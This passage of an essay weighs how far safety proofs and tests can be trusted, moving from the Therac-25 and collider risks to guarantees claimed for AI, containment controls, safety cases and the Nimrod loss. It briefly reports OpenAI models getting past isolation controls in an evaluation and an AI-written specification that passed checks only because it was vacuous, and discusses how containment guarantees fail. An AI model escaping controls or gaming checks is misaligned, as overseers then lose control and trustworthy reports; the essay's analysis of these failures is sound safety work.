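where the upright bar means "given". An analyst who calculates a risk of one in a billion has estimated only P(X | A), the risk if the argument is sound. An argument can allow for mistakes in some of its parts, but not for every way in which it might itself be mistaken.

Suppose a reader thinks the analyst's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the failure would have a one in a hundred chance of happening if it is. The risk is then

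> 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻² × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

or one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the analyst's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so more work to lower the 10⁻⁹ would make no difference. AECL's 10⁻¹¹ for the computer selecting the wrong energy was an estimate of P(X | A), where A included the assumption that the program had no dangerous errors.

The correction matters much less for ordinary risks. If the analyst had calculated 10 percent, the same doubts would change it to 9.99 percent.

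Ord and colleagues write that when P(X | A) is extremely low, practically any value of P(X | not A) will be higher, so doubt about the argument raises the estimate. This is usually true, but the LessWrong post *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives a counterexample, in which a man called Bob has a tiny chance of winning a lottery. The lottery might be fixed, but there is no more reason to think it is fixed for Bob than for anyone else, so his chance stays the same. Doubt about an argument raises the estimate of a failure only if the failure would be more likely if the argument were wrong. This is normally true of safety arguments, because engineers write them to rule out something the machine might otherwise do.

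### When the claimed risk is zero

A structural impossibility claim sets P(X | A) to zero, so the first term disappears:

> P(X) = P(X | not A) × P(not A).

When an argument concludes that a failure is impossible, all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the argument is unsound. Here, a sound argument needs correct assumptions and a correct specification as well as valid reasoning.

If a system with a flawed proof is as risky as a system with no proof, a proof with a one in a hundred chance of being flawed makes the system about 100 times safer. The improvement will be smaller if people remove other safeguards because of the proof, as AECL did when it relied on software instead of interlocks, because a flaw then does more harm.

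The more assumptions an argument makes, the more likely it is that at least one is false. If an argument has seven independent assumptions, each 99 percent likely to hold, the chance that they all hold is 0.99⁷, or about 93 percent. (If they are not independent, the chance that at least one is false is still between 1 and 7 percent.) If the chance of failure when an assumption is false is one in a hundred, the resulting risk is about 0.07 percent, even though the argument may be valid and nobody seriously doubts any one assumption.

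Setting P(X | not A) at one in a hundred may be reasonable for accidents, since a false assumption often does no harm. A capable adversary who searches for the false assumption pushes P(X | not A) towards 1 and the total risk in this example towards 7 percent. Govindavajhala and Appel's program for exploiting memory errors illustrates this. An adversary can also raise P(not A) by making an assumption false, as in a Rowhammer attack.

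In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) suggest handling a doubtful assumption conservatively, by supposing that the system will fail whenever the assumption is false. They were discussing accidental faults, but the advice suits deliberate attacks even better.

A flaw in an argument affects every system that relies on it. Suppose a company has 1,000 machines, each with a one in 100,000 chance of failing this year. If the risks are independent, there is about a 1 percent chance of any failure, and it would probably involve only one machine. Now suppose the risk comes from a shared argument that has a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, and that each machine has a 1 percent chance of failing if it is. The chance of any failure is then only about 0.1 percent, but about ten machines would fail. The average risk per machine is the same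 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

### How often arguments are wrong

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence about P(not A). Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Journals don't retract every seriously flawed paper, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher.

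People also make mistakes in simple arithmetic. Studies suggest that hospital staff give a wrong dose about 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though they have good reason to calculate doses carefully. A sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors in roughly 11 percent of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. Ord and colleagues think people who assess risks are probably more careful than this, but not by many orders of magnitude. They suggest a one in a thousand chance of a mistake in each simple calculation.

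These figures make it hard to believe that any single human argument has only a one in a billion chance of being wrong. However, none of them comes from safety arguments, which may be checked more than a typical paper, and a rounding error seldom makes a safe machine dangerous.

An argument can also fail because its background theory is inadequate or its model leaves something out, and a proof checker can't detect such an omission. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model had neglected the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

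The most useful statistic would be how often a proved property turns out to be false of the real system. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that nobody was collecting it. Bug counts for verified software do not provide this rate, because researchers chose which systems to examine.

### Two particle colliders

The main example in *Probing the Improbable* is the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. One worry was that RHIC, a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, might create a lump of "strange matter" that would convert all the ordinary matter it touched into more strange matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe. If those collisions produced dangerous lumps, some would end up inside newly forming stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see more exploding stars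 than they do. From this, the physicists calculated a risk of less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year.

The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent. The total risk would then stay close to the calculated limit only if the chance of disaster were below about one in a million even when the argument was flawed.

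In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if such disasters were common, anyone able to consider the question would be living on a planet that had escaped them. After correcting for this, they calculated a risk of less than 10⁻¹² per year. Ord and colleagues fairly present this as a demonstrated flaw in an important safety argument. But correcting it lowered the upper limit on the risk, so the case is also a reminder that a flawed argument for safety can have a true conclusion.

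The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva was that it might create dangerous black holes. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. No single argument is reliable enough to support a probability that low.

The safety analysis that Mangano wrote with Steven Giddings was more careful. It gave no probability and had three layers:

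1. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once.
2. If they did not evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would then have stopped inside the Earth, so its survival would be good evidence that they are harmless.
3. If they neither evaporated nor kept their charge, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last, or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

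If each of the three layers had an independent one in a hundred chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong one time in a million. They share some physics, so they are not fully independent, but together they are still much stronger than any one alone.

Ord and colleagues praised this approach but did not think it settled the matter. With 6.5 billion lives at stake and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw in the argument, expected deaths would exceed about 1,000 unless the chance of disaster, given a flaw, was below 0.15 percent. They thought it too bold to assume a chance that low without a separate argument. Both colliders then ran for years without disaster, but this is little help in judging who was right, because we would expect the same result whether the risk was one in a billion or one in 10,000.

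### Why testing cannot fill the gap

A long record without failures doesn't depend on an argument about the design, so testing might seem a good way to check one. It works for modest claims. Littlewood and Strigini consider a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. If the tester began with no opinion about the failure rate, and the rate is constant, then

> P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

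After 1,000 hours without a failure, a program has about a 99 percent chance of getting through a ten-hour flight, but only a 50 percent chance of lasting another 1,000 hours. A 50 percent chance of a billion hours without failure would require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. Even if nothing had gone wrong, AECL's 2,700 hours of use would have justified only 50 percent confidence in another 2,700 hours without failure.

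A tester who starts out confident in the program can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of that confidence comes from the starting belief. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a tester who expects a million hours without failure after only 1,000 hours of testing must essentially have believed it beforehand. That belief would have to come from an argument about the design, and the argument may be flawed.

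Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach the same conclusion from a different calculation. A system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would fail about once in ten billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Testing is practical for a few slow systems, because a computer can run through their decisions faster than they occur in use. If a system makes one decision a day and each takes a tenth of a second to test, the time falls to about 16 months. But a flight control system may handle ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that speed would save no time.

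Faster computers have made much longer simulated tests possible. As Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011, this shifts the doubt to whether the test setup is trustworthy and whether the program that checks the results is correct.

Engineers have also had separate teams write versions of the same program, with the computer taking a majority vote of their outputs. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in ten billion hours. But if some inputs are hard for every team, the true rate might be once in ten million hours, and a century of testing would probably not reveal the difference. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict.

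A NASA web page that Butler maintained concluded that developers of life-critical systems must use formal methods because nobody can measure such low failure rates. That is a good reason to write proofs, but it gives no estimate of the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini think proofs and good engineering practice are better evidence for the "probability of perfection", the chance that the software has no faults, than for a failure rate. This kind of probability suits a structural claim well, because it measures how likely the claim is to be true, not how often the system will fail.

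This probability is especially useful when a system has two different safeguards. Suppose testing shows that one shutdown system for a reactor fails on 1 in 10,000 demands, and engineers think a simpler, verified one has a 1 in 100 chance of containing any fault. Both can fail together only if the verified system has a fault, so the chance of both failing on a given demand is at most about one in a million. This figure doesn't require an extraordinary claim about either safeguard. The calculation doesn't hold against an attacker, who can choose the demands on which the tested system fails.

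### The objection that anyone can invent the numbers

A critic might say that the formula can justify any worry, because people have to estimate P(not A) and P(X | not A) and can make both up. A reader made this point in a comment on *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog. He proposed that dropping a pencil might turn all matter into pencil. If physicists have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong to dismiss this, and the theory has a 1 in 10 chance of being true if they are wrong, then the expected death toll from dropping a pencil is 60,000.

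In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2025) makes a more general objection to what he calls "manufactured probabilities". Longtermists give great weight to the effects of our actions on the far future, and he argues that some of them defend an implausible claim by giving it a probability of, say, 1 percent, without much new evidence, and then pointing out that the stakes are enormous. But anyone can name a rival claim with equally high stakes. His example is a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. Most such claims must have tiny probabilities, because they can't all be true. Thorstad does not discuss Ord and colleagues, but his objection would apply to anyone who made up a value for P(X | not A).

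Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the philosophers he criticizes, replied that his 1 percent was meant to illustrate how expected value works. He added that people disagree about what is implausible, so a sceptic's near-zero probability needs defending too. He also argued that we can often know that some estimate above zero is better than zero without knowing which estimate is best. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) similarly argues that rough, disputed expert estimates are unavoidable when people have to make a choice. These are good reasons to include the second term, since leaving it out means assuming that the argument can't be wrong, but they don't explain why we should dismiss the pencil and not the Therac-25.

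The best reply is that the probabilities need evidence, and engineers often have some. Similar arguments have failed before, which is evidence about P(not A), the probability that the argument is unsound. Engineers also usually know of a way the failure could happen. For example, the Therac-25's beam was strong enough to kill, and a DC-10 with three cut pipes would lose its hydraulic fluid. Nobody knows of any way that dropping a pencil could destroy the world. Ord and colleagues add that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two imaginary risks cancel out. The risks of a radiation machine with an interlock and one without don't cancel out in this way.

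The estimates don't have to be precise. Suppose a reasonable person could put the chance of a flaw anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, and the chance of failure given a flaw anywhere from 1 in 100 to certainty. The risk is then between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10. This range is too wide for a hospital to know how dangerous its machine is, but even the lowest value is 10,000 times a claimed risk of 1 in a billion, which may be enough to justify a cheap interlock.

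Thorstad's objection is much stronger against the worries about colliders. The feared disasters depended on speculative physics, no collider had ever caused one, and Ord and colleagues said few would dispute that little was known about P(X | not A).

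## What guarantees are now claimed for AI systems

Like the engineers who tried to certify flight software, researchers who want guarantees for AI can't show by testing that a failure is rare enough. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) points out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results also apply only to conditions like those of the test. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene, its failure rate on similar roads is probably below one per million miles. But the rate may rise if other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

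### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose what they call guaranteed safe AI, which has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, in a form that others can audit

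The result has the same conditional form as most proofs about software. It guarantees that the system meets the specification, P, only relative to the world model, M.

"Guaranteed" can mean several things for AI systems. The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system will never violate its specification, whatever input it receives. A weaker one is an upper limit on the probability of a violation, and the weakest is an estimate of that limit, which becomes more accurate with more computation. Only the proof supports a claim that a violation is structurally impossible, so readers told that a system is "guaranteed safe" need to know which kind of guarantee the developer means.

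The definition also requires the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. Suppose a car on a wet road needs between 35 and 50 meters to stop, and the world model allows for anything from 30 to 60. A proof that the car is safe at every stopping distance in the model covers the real car, even though the modeled range is wider than necessary. The proof doesn't cover the car on ice, where it needs 80 meters to stop. The verifier can't detect that the model leaves out ice, so it could issue a valid certificate for a system that doesn't meet the definition.

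### The British programme in 2026

Dalrymple led the Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government. ARIA (2026) reported in April that after almost three years he had handed the programme over to Nora Ammann, another author of the 2024 paper.

The programme originally aimed to show that the most capable AI models could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. That success was then meant to help build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper".

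In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that AI had progressed faster than expected, so the programme had cancelled its machine-learning strand and moved £18 million into tools for building models and checking proofs. Ammann also wrote that an international consensus on gatekeepers had become "less likely" to arrive in time. The programme's first applications will be in cybersecurity, and it is due to end in late 2027. ARIA writes on its web page about the programme, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that the core mission of building a mathematical toolkit "remains the same". That is true of the toolkit, but work on making society more resilient has replaced the plan to build a consensus around gatekeepers.

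Much of the new plan concerns guarantees for things that AI produces, such as code and chip designs, rather than for the AI models themselves. Ammann acknowledges that as proofs grow, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. She also writes that any theorem stored in the planned system would be true "modulo the proof checker and its axioms". Two months later, two of Lean's kernels accepted the false proof about the Collatz conjecture.

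### A 100 percent guarantee, given the assumptions

In April 2025 more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Their report, the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), describes formal verification as providing "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions". The 100% applies to the step from the assumptions to the conclusion and does not measure how likely the assumptions are to be true.

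The same passage acknowledges that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, were on the committee that planned the report, so this admission does not come from opponents of the approach.

The report also suggests guaranteeing only some parts of a system. One method is to turn some of what an AI system has learned into ordinary code that people can verify. A physicist can usually write a program for steering a rocket, but not one that reproduces how they recognize a parent's face. An AI system might likewise be able to write code for only part of what it has learned.

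In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) also treat such guarantees as future work. They asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research what would most improve AI security, and formal verification of security properties ranked ninth in importance. One author co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing AI agents, and they disclose that this recommendation could expand the company's market.

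### Two conditional claims

Other researchers already claim guarantees for particular designs. In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe external controls on an AI system that operates critical machinery, such as a car. They call the controls "unbreakable", provided their cryptographic assumptions hold and the AI has no physical means of attack. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) claim a guarantee for an agentic framework, the software through which an AI model acts on other systems. They describe the guarantee as independent of alignment, meaning that it does not depend on whether the model's behavior matches its developers' intentions.

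| | Wang and colleagues | Moon and Varshney |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Every command that reaches the machinery is acceptable | Every modeled effect of the framework complies with its policy |
| Adversary | An AI with "infinite intelligence" and full knowledge of the design | An AI that may choose any action the framework recognizes |
| Main assumptions | The AI and the machinery run on separate devices; the cryptography is sound; people can write good enough rules | Every outside effect goes through the verified software; the policy captures what people want |
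| Exclusions | Physical attacks; whether the rules are complete | Timing, side channels, concurrency and hardware; truthfulness and deception |
| Proof | Set out on paper | Checked by computer |

Both papers state their main assumptions, but Wang and colleagues are less consistent about how much they have shown. In their abstract they describe eliminating "all identified attack vectors", but in their list of contributions they say they enumerated "all conceivable attack paths". Nobody can show that a list contains every conceivable attack, and AECL's fault tree had the same limitation.

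The experiments also tested a much weaker adversary than the one in the claim. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, planned routes across grids of up to 7 × 7 squares, with ten random maps of each size. On the largest maps, the controls raised its success rate from 10 to 100 percent. This is reasonable evidence that the controls catch a weak model's mistakes, but little evidence of how they would perform against an AI with infinite intelligence.

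### Four conditions

Kang and Kim set four conditions for relying on a safety proof, which concern its checker, its logical theory, its definitions, and the match between its model and the deployed system. Many proofs can share a checker and a theory, so people can examine those once and reuse the result. The match between model and system must be examined for every deployment, and an adversary will test it too. In July 2026, OpenAI models got past the isolation controls in an evaluation, and Kang and Kim attribute this to such a mismatch.

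Moon and Varshney do better than Wang and colleagues on checking because they used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and include it in their trusted base. Wang and colleagues' written proof has slips that a checker would reject. Its last step cites itself as a premise, and a command is written as equal to a set of commands instead of as a member of that set. These are probably typing mistakes and easy to correct, but they show that no computer checked the proof in this form.

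Consistency matters because a consistent theory cannot prove that an unsafe program is safe. If a program is unsafe, some run of it ends in a failure, and the theory can prove this by following that run step by step. If the theory also proved the program safe, it would be inconsistent.

One of Wang and colleagues' premises raises a problem here. It concerns hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short fingerprint. In words, they say that two different inputs could share a fingerprint, but that this is too improbable to matter. Their formal premise is that it never happens:

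> hash(x) = hash(y) if and only if x = y.

The proof assumes that different inputs always have different fingerprints, which is false of every hash function in ordinary use. A 256-bit fingerprint has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, but there are infinitely many possible inputs, so some inputs must share one. Adding the fact that fingerprints have a fixed length would make the proof's premises contradict each other. Cryptographers normally assume only that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same fingerprint. The proof could probably be adapted to that assumption, but it would then show that a break is extremely unlikely, not impossible.

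Wang and colleagues also calculate that if each of the world's 8 billion people contributed a 128-core processor, guessing a 256-bit key would take about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years. The figure holds only if nobody has a faster method than trying every key and the key has not leaked. They call their cryptographic assumptions "axiomatic cryptographic theorems", which makes them sound better established than assumptions are.

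The definitions are a weak point in both papers. Wang and colleagues assume that people can write rules that cover foreseeable risks. But their formal version requires that some set of rules make every command acceptable in every state, including unforeseen ones. They treat whether the rules are complete as outside the paper's scope. The proof therefore assumes that good enough rules exist and concludes that the machinery is safe when the controls enforce them. It also assumes that the software enforcing the rules works as designed.

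Moon and Varshney had AI models write the formal specification. In one comparison, they let the AI see the program while it wrote the specification. The AI left the records covered by one safety condition empty, so the condition was true only because it had nothing to apply to. The proof still passed, and so did three tests meant to catch poor specifications. Moon and Varshney found this flaw themselves and explain which further check would be needed. The theorem about one of SP1's instructions was true for a similar reason.

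They also acknowledge that the theorem covers a mathematical description of the framework, not the running Python program, and they recommend adding a conventional sandbox beneath it. So far they have verified one deliberately small framework with four kinds of action. Their claim is the more credible of the two, mainly because it is narrower. A customer who read only the subtitle, "AI Safety Guarantees Independent of Alignment", might not realize that the guarantee does not cover an AI that lies.

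### The claim that no guarantee is possible

Some writers claim the opposite, that nobody can ever guarantee the safety of advanced AI. This is also an impossibility claim, and it too may be stronger than the theorem behind it supports.

The usual authority is Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns the function that a program computes, meaning which output it gives for each input. If some programs' functions have a certain property and others' do not, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its function has it. Kang and Kim point out that the theorem does not strictly apply to escaping from a sandbox, because that is something a program does during a run, not a property of its function. But the same kind of argument works:

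1. Take a program Q that violates the safety specification.
2. For any program E, write a combined program that harmlessly simulates E and then, if E ever finishes, runs Q.
3. The combined program is unsafe if E finishes, and safe if E runs forever.
4. A procedure that could sort every program into safe and unsafe would therefore reveal whether any given program finishes. Turing proved that no procedure can do this.

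Kang and Kim also prove that better AI does not remove this limit. An AI system that must stop searching for flaws after a set number of attempts will find nothing in infinitely many unsafe programs.

None of this rules out a proof about one particular program. Engineers can also refuse to deploy programs they can't verify. Java's bytecode verifier rejects any program that it can't show to be well typed, including some harmless ones, so it doesn't have to classify every program correctly. Kang and Kim similarly recommend designing a system that contains an AI agent so that the system's safety is proved before deployment. They acknowledge that some safe programs can't be proved safe in a given theory, and that nobody can know in advance how long a search for a proof will take.

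Haider argues in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* that complete control of advanced AI is unattainable. Haider uses "complete control" to mean that the AI meets every safety requirement and that its actions are fully predictable. But safety does not require full predictability. A programmer can prove that a chess program's next move will be legal without being able to predict the move.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, makes a more technical argument. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data *x*, written K(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Here *x* records an AI system's input, its output and the policy that the output should follow. Hasan proves that for any fixed, sound verifier and any large enough number *n*, the verifier cannot prove a statement of the form

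> *x* complies with the policy, and K(*x*) > *n*.

Suppose that it could. A short program could then search all possible proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, and then output the *x* in that statement. This program would need a fixed number of bits, plus roughly log *n* bits to store *n*. For large *n* that is far fewer than *n*, so K(*x*) would be less than *n*, which contradicts the statement.

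Hasan's argument does not support the conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant record above a given complexity. It shows only that the verifier can't prove that a record *x* is complex, and the verifier may still be able to prove that *x* complies. For example, if the policy is a speed limit, a verifier can compare the car's speed with the limit, however complex the rest of the record is. Hasan recommends that every output come with its own proof of compliance. This is sensible, but some fixed program would have to check those proofs, and by Hasan's conclusion it could not certify them all.

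### Practical objections

The practical case against guarantees is stronger than the mathematical one. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about symbols, while the most important threats involve the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but nobody proved that the landing would succeed. According to one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, and about half of these missions have failed. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 percent.

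Dickson also doubts that anyone can build a good enough world model. To prove that a new virus is harmless, researchers would have to simulate its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also need detailed data about the body. Google's scientists mapped about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. A map of a whole brain at the same level of detail would need about a million times as much.

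A reader commented that Dickson was attacking a more ambitious proposal than researchers had made. The researchers had suggested proving narrower properties, such as that a DNA synthesizer cannot make certain pathogens, which would not require simulating a human body. This is a good reply, but a narrower property also gives less protection, and someone would still have to decide which pathogens it should cover.

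Dickson also writes that supporters mostly hope for failure rates of zero. That is unfair to Dalrymple and colleagues, whose definition allows a guarantee that the probability of harm is below some limit. But a probability calculated from a world model is no more reliable than the model, so Dickson's main objection still applies.

Since Dickson wrote, AI has made proofs much easier to produce. AI agents wrote both lean-zip and Philipp's security software, along with their proofs. This weakens objections based on the labor of writing proofs, but it does not make world models more accurate. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, broadly favors using AI to write verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. ARIA's decision to start with cybersecurity fits these objections, because software is much easier to model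 than a virus or a human body.

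## How to state and audit a guarantee for an AI system

People who rely on a guarantee for an AI system usually see a sentence in an announcement, not the theorem or tests behind it. To use the guarantee safely, they need to know what it covers and what would invalidate it. The developers of the seL4 microkernel publish this information about their proofs unusually clearly, and anyone writing a guarantee for an AI system could copy much of their method.

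### seL4 as a model

seL4's developers list seven assumptions about the kernel and its hardware, and mention two more about logic and their proof checker. In some cases they also explain what users have to do. For example, some devices, such as network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor. The proofs assume that no such device is present or that none misbehaves, for instance by overwriting the kernel. A company that installs one must therefore verify its driver, the software that controls the device, or the proofs no longer apply.

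The developers also explain which proof needs which assumption. Only the proof that secrets do not leak depends on the assumption about side channels, so a user who cares only about unauthorized changes to data can ignore that assumption. The developers also admit that one part of the argument, about how the kernel itself uses memory, relies on a set of conditions that no proof checker forces to be complete. On this point, they write, "you have to trust us".

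The seL4 project is just as clear about which code its proofs cover. According to an answer on the project's forum, *Which code is verified?*, every piece of C code in the kernel has a proof, has an explicit assumption about it, or never runs as part of the kernel. If anything is missing, the proof fails. The project's proofs page adds that some properties hold only on certain processors and configurations, and refers readers to a list.

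With a list like this, people can decide whether to trust a system by checking a few specific things instead of reading thousands of lines of code. But seL4's developers don't know which processor or network card a customer will use, so they can't say who should do the checking. Whoever deploys the system has to specify that.

### What a guarantee should contain

A usable guarantee states the property, the system and its version, the behaviors covered, the assumptions, the exclusions, what would show the guarantee to be false, and which changes would void it. Each assumption needs evidence and an owner.

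The guaranteed property should be one that an outsider can check. Researchers at a workshop in Philadelphia used "safety" for anything from a car never exceeding the speed limit to the idea that "bad things do not happen", according to *Science of Safe AI* (2025). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) found that a vague property makes review very difficult. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Google DeepMind published one arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The safety case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it themselves as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

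The reviewers also could not tell whether the "AI model" included its tools, memory and surrounding software. They did not know whether "internal deployment" covered only Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Version numbers matter too, because readers need them to tell which system a guarantee covers. Gunton notes that the published proofs for SP1 do not record which version of SP1 they describe.

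A guarantee can depend on an assumption about an ordinary setting. The SP1 proofs apply only when one of SP1's own memory protection features is switched off. Someone who turned it on, perhaps hoping for more security, would lose the guarantee. Each assumption therefore needs an owner, a person or team who can keep it true and will tell the others if it stops being true.

An exclusion is an event that the guarantee does not cover. It differs from an assumption, which must be true for the guarantee to hold.

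A guarantee also needs to state when it stops applying. Some of the abilities that Gemini 2.5 Pro supposedly lacked would make it a better product, so its developer has reasons to add them to later models. Barrett and colleagues therefore want the safety case to explain what observed behavior would make it invalid. Changes in how people use a system can also invalidate a guarantee. In a paper on the oil and gas industry for the MIT Energy Initiative, Leveson notes that many major accidents follow a change in a system or its operation.

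### Rewriting "the agent cannot reach the internet"

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to fix bugs in its software, and the agent's developer announces that "the agent cannot reach the internet". It is unclear whether "the agent" includes programs that the agent starts, or whether "reach" includes messages that another computer passes on. For many agents the claim would be false, because they send every request over the internet to a model on another company's computers.

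In this imaginary case, the model runs on the company's own server. The agent works in a virtual machine and exchanges code with a second internal server. The guarantee could read as follows.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Property | The agent cannot exchange network messages with any computer outside the company, directly or through another computer |
| System | Release 4.2 of the agent and every program it starts, on virtual machine version 118 with firewall rules version 31 |
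| Behaviors covered | Everything the agent does from start-up to shutdown, including deliberate attempts to connect |
| Exclusions | Work that staff copy or carry outside; signals through timing, sound or power |
| What would show it false | The network monitor records a message between the agent and an outside computer, or a test message gets out |
| What ends it | Any change to the agent, the virtual machine, the firewall rules or either server; otherwise, March 1 |

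The assumptions need a table of their own.

| Assumption | Evidence | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| The firewall blocks everything except the two internal servers | Daily test from inside the virtual machine | Network team |
| The virtual machine has no other connection | Monthly scan for actual connections | Network team |
| The processor and the virtual machine software confine the agent | Security updates from the suppliers; no proof | Infrastructure team |
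| Neither server passes the agent's messages outside | Review and test after every change | Teams that run the servers |
| Nobody changes these settings without approval | Nightly comparison with an approved copy | Security team |

The assumption about the two servers is easy to overlook, but if either server forwarded messages, the agent could reach the internet indirectly.

How often a check runs determines how long a failure can go unnoticed. If a firewall rule breaks at a random moment, a daily test will detect it about half a day later on average. The monthly scan would detect a new connection after about 15 days on average. Once the company sees the two figures together, it might decide to scan more often.

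The table also shows that the evidence for the virtual machine is weak. The company should not hide this, given the attacks researchers have found on such boundaries. It could bar the agent from handling customer data until there is a second barrier.

### Safety cases and the Nimrod Review

Safety cases are the usual way to present a claim like this with its evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces their formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute has published templates. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a typical process, in which the developer prepares the safety case before a major decision and an independent third party reviews it.

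It is unclear how much safety cases affect decisions. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used its safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if it was only research. They also called the safety case unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a model. They thought the test results moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on those tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use.

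Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers tend to write safety cases after development, to justify a release. They warn that a safety case written too late can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise in approving whatever already exists. Aircraft, by contrast, are safe because of decisions that engineers make throughout development, and final tests are only part of the argument for their safety.

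The phrase comes from *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave's investigation into the loss of a British military aircraft. On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before.

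Haddon-Cave's executive summary, reprinted online as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE had left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", including the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft. The ministry's team later rated that hazard "Tolerable". Many people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

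This fits one of Leveson's main criticisms of safety cases, which *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarizes as confirmation bias: people who set out to show a system is safe look for evidence that it is. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have shown that writing a safety case without this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. In a mailing-list discussion titled *NYTimes*, Leveson (2014) argued that a required process avoids the problem because engineers do not choose which information to give the regulator.

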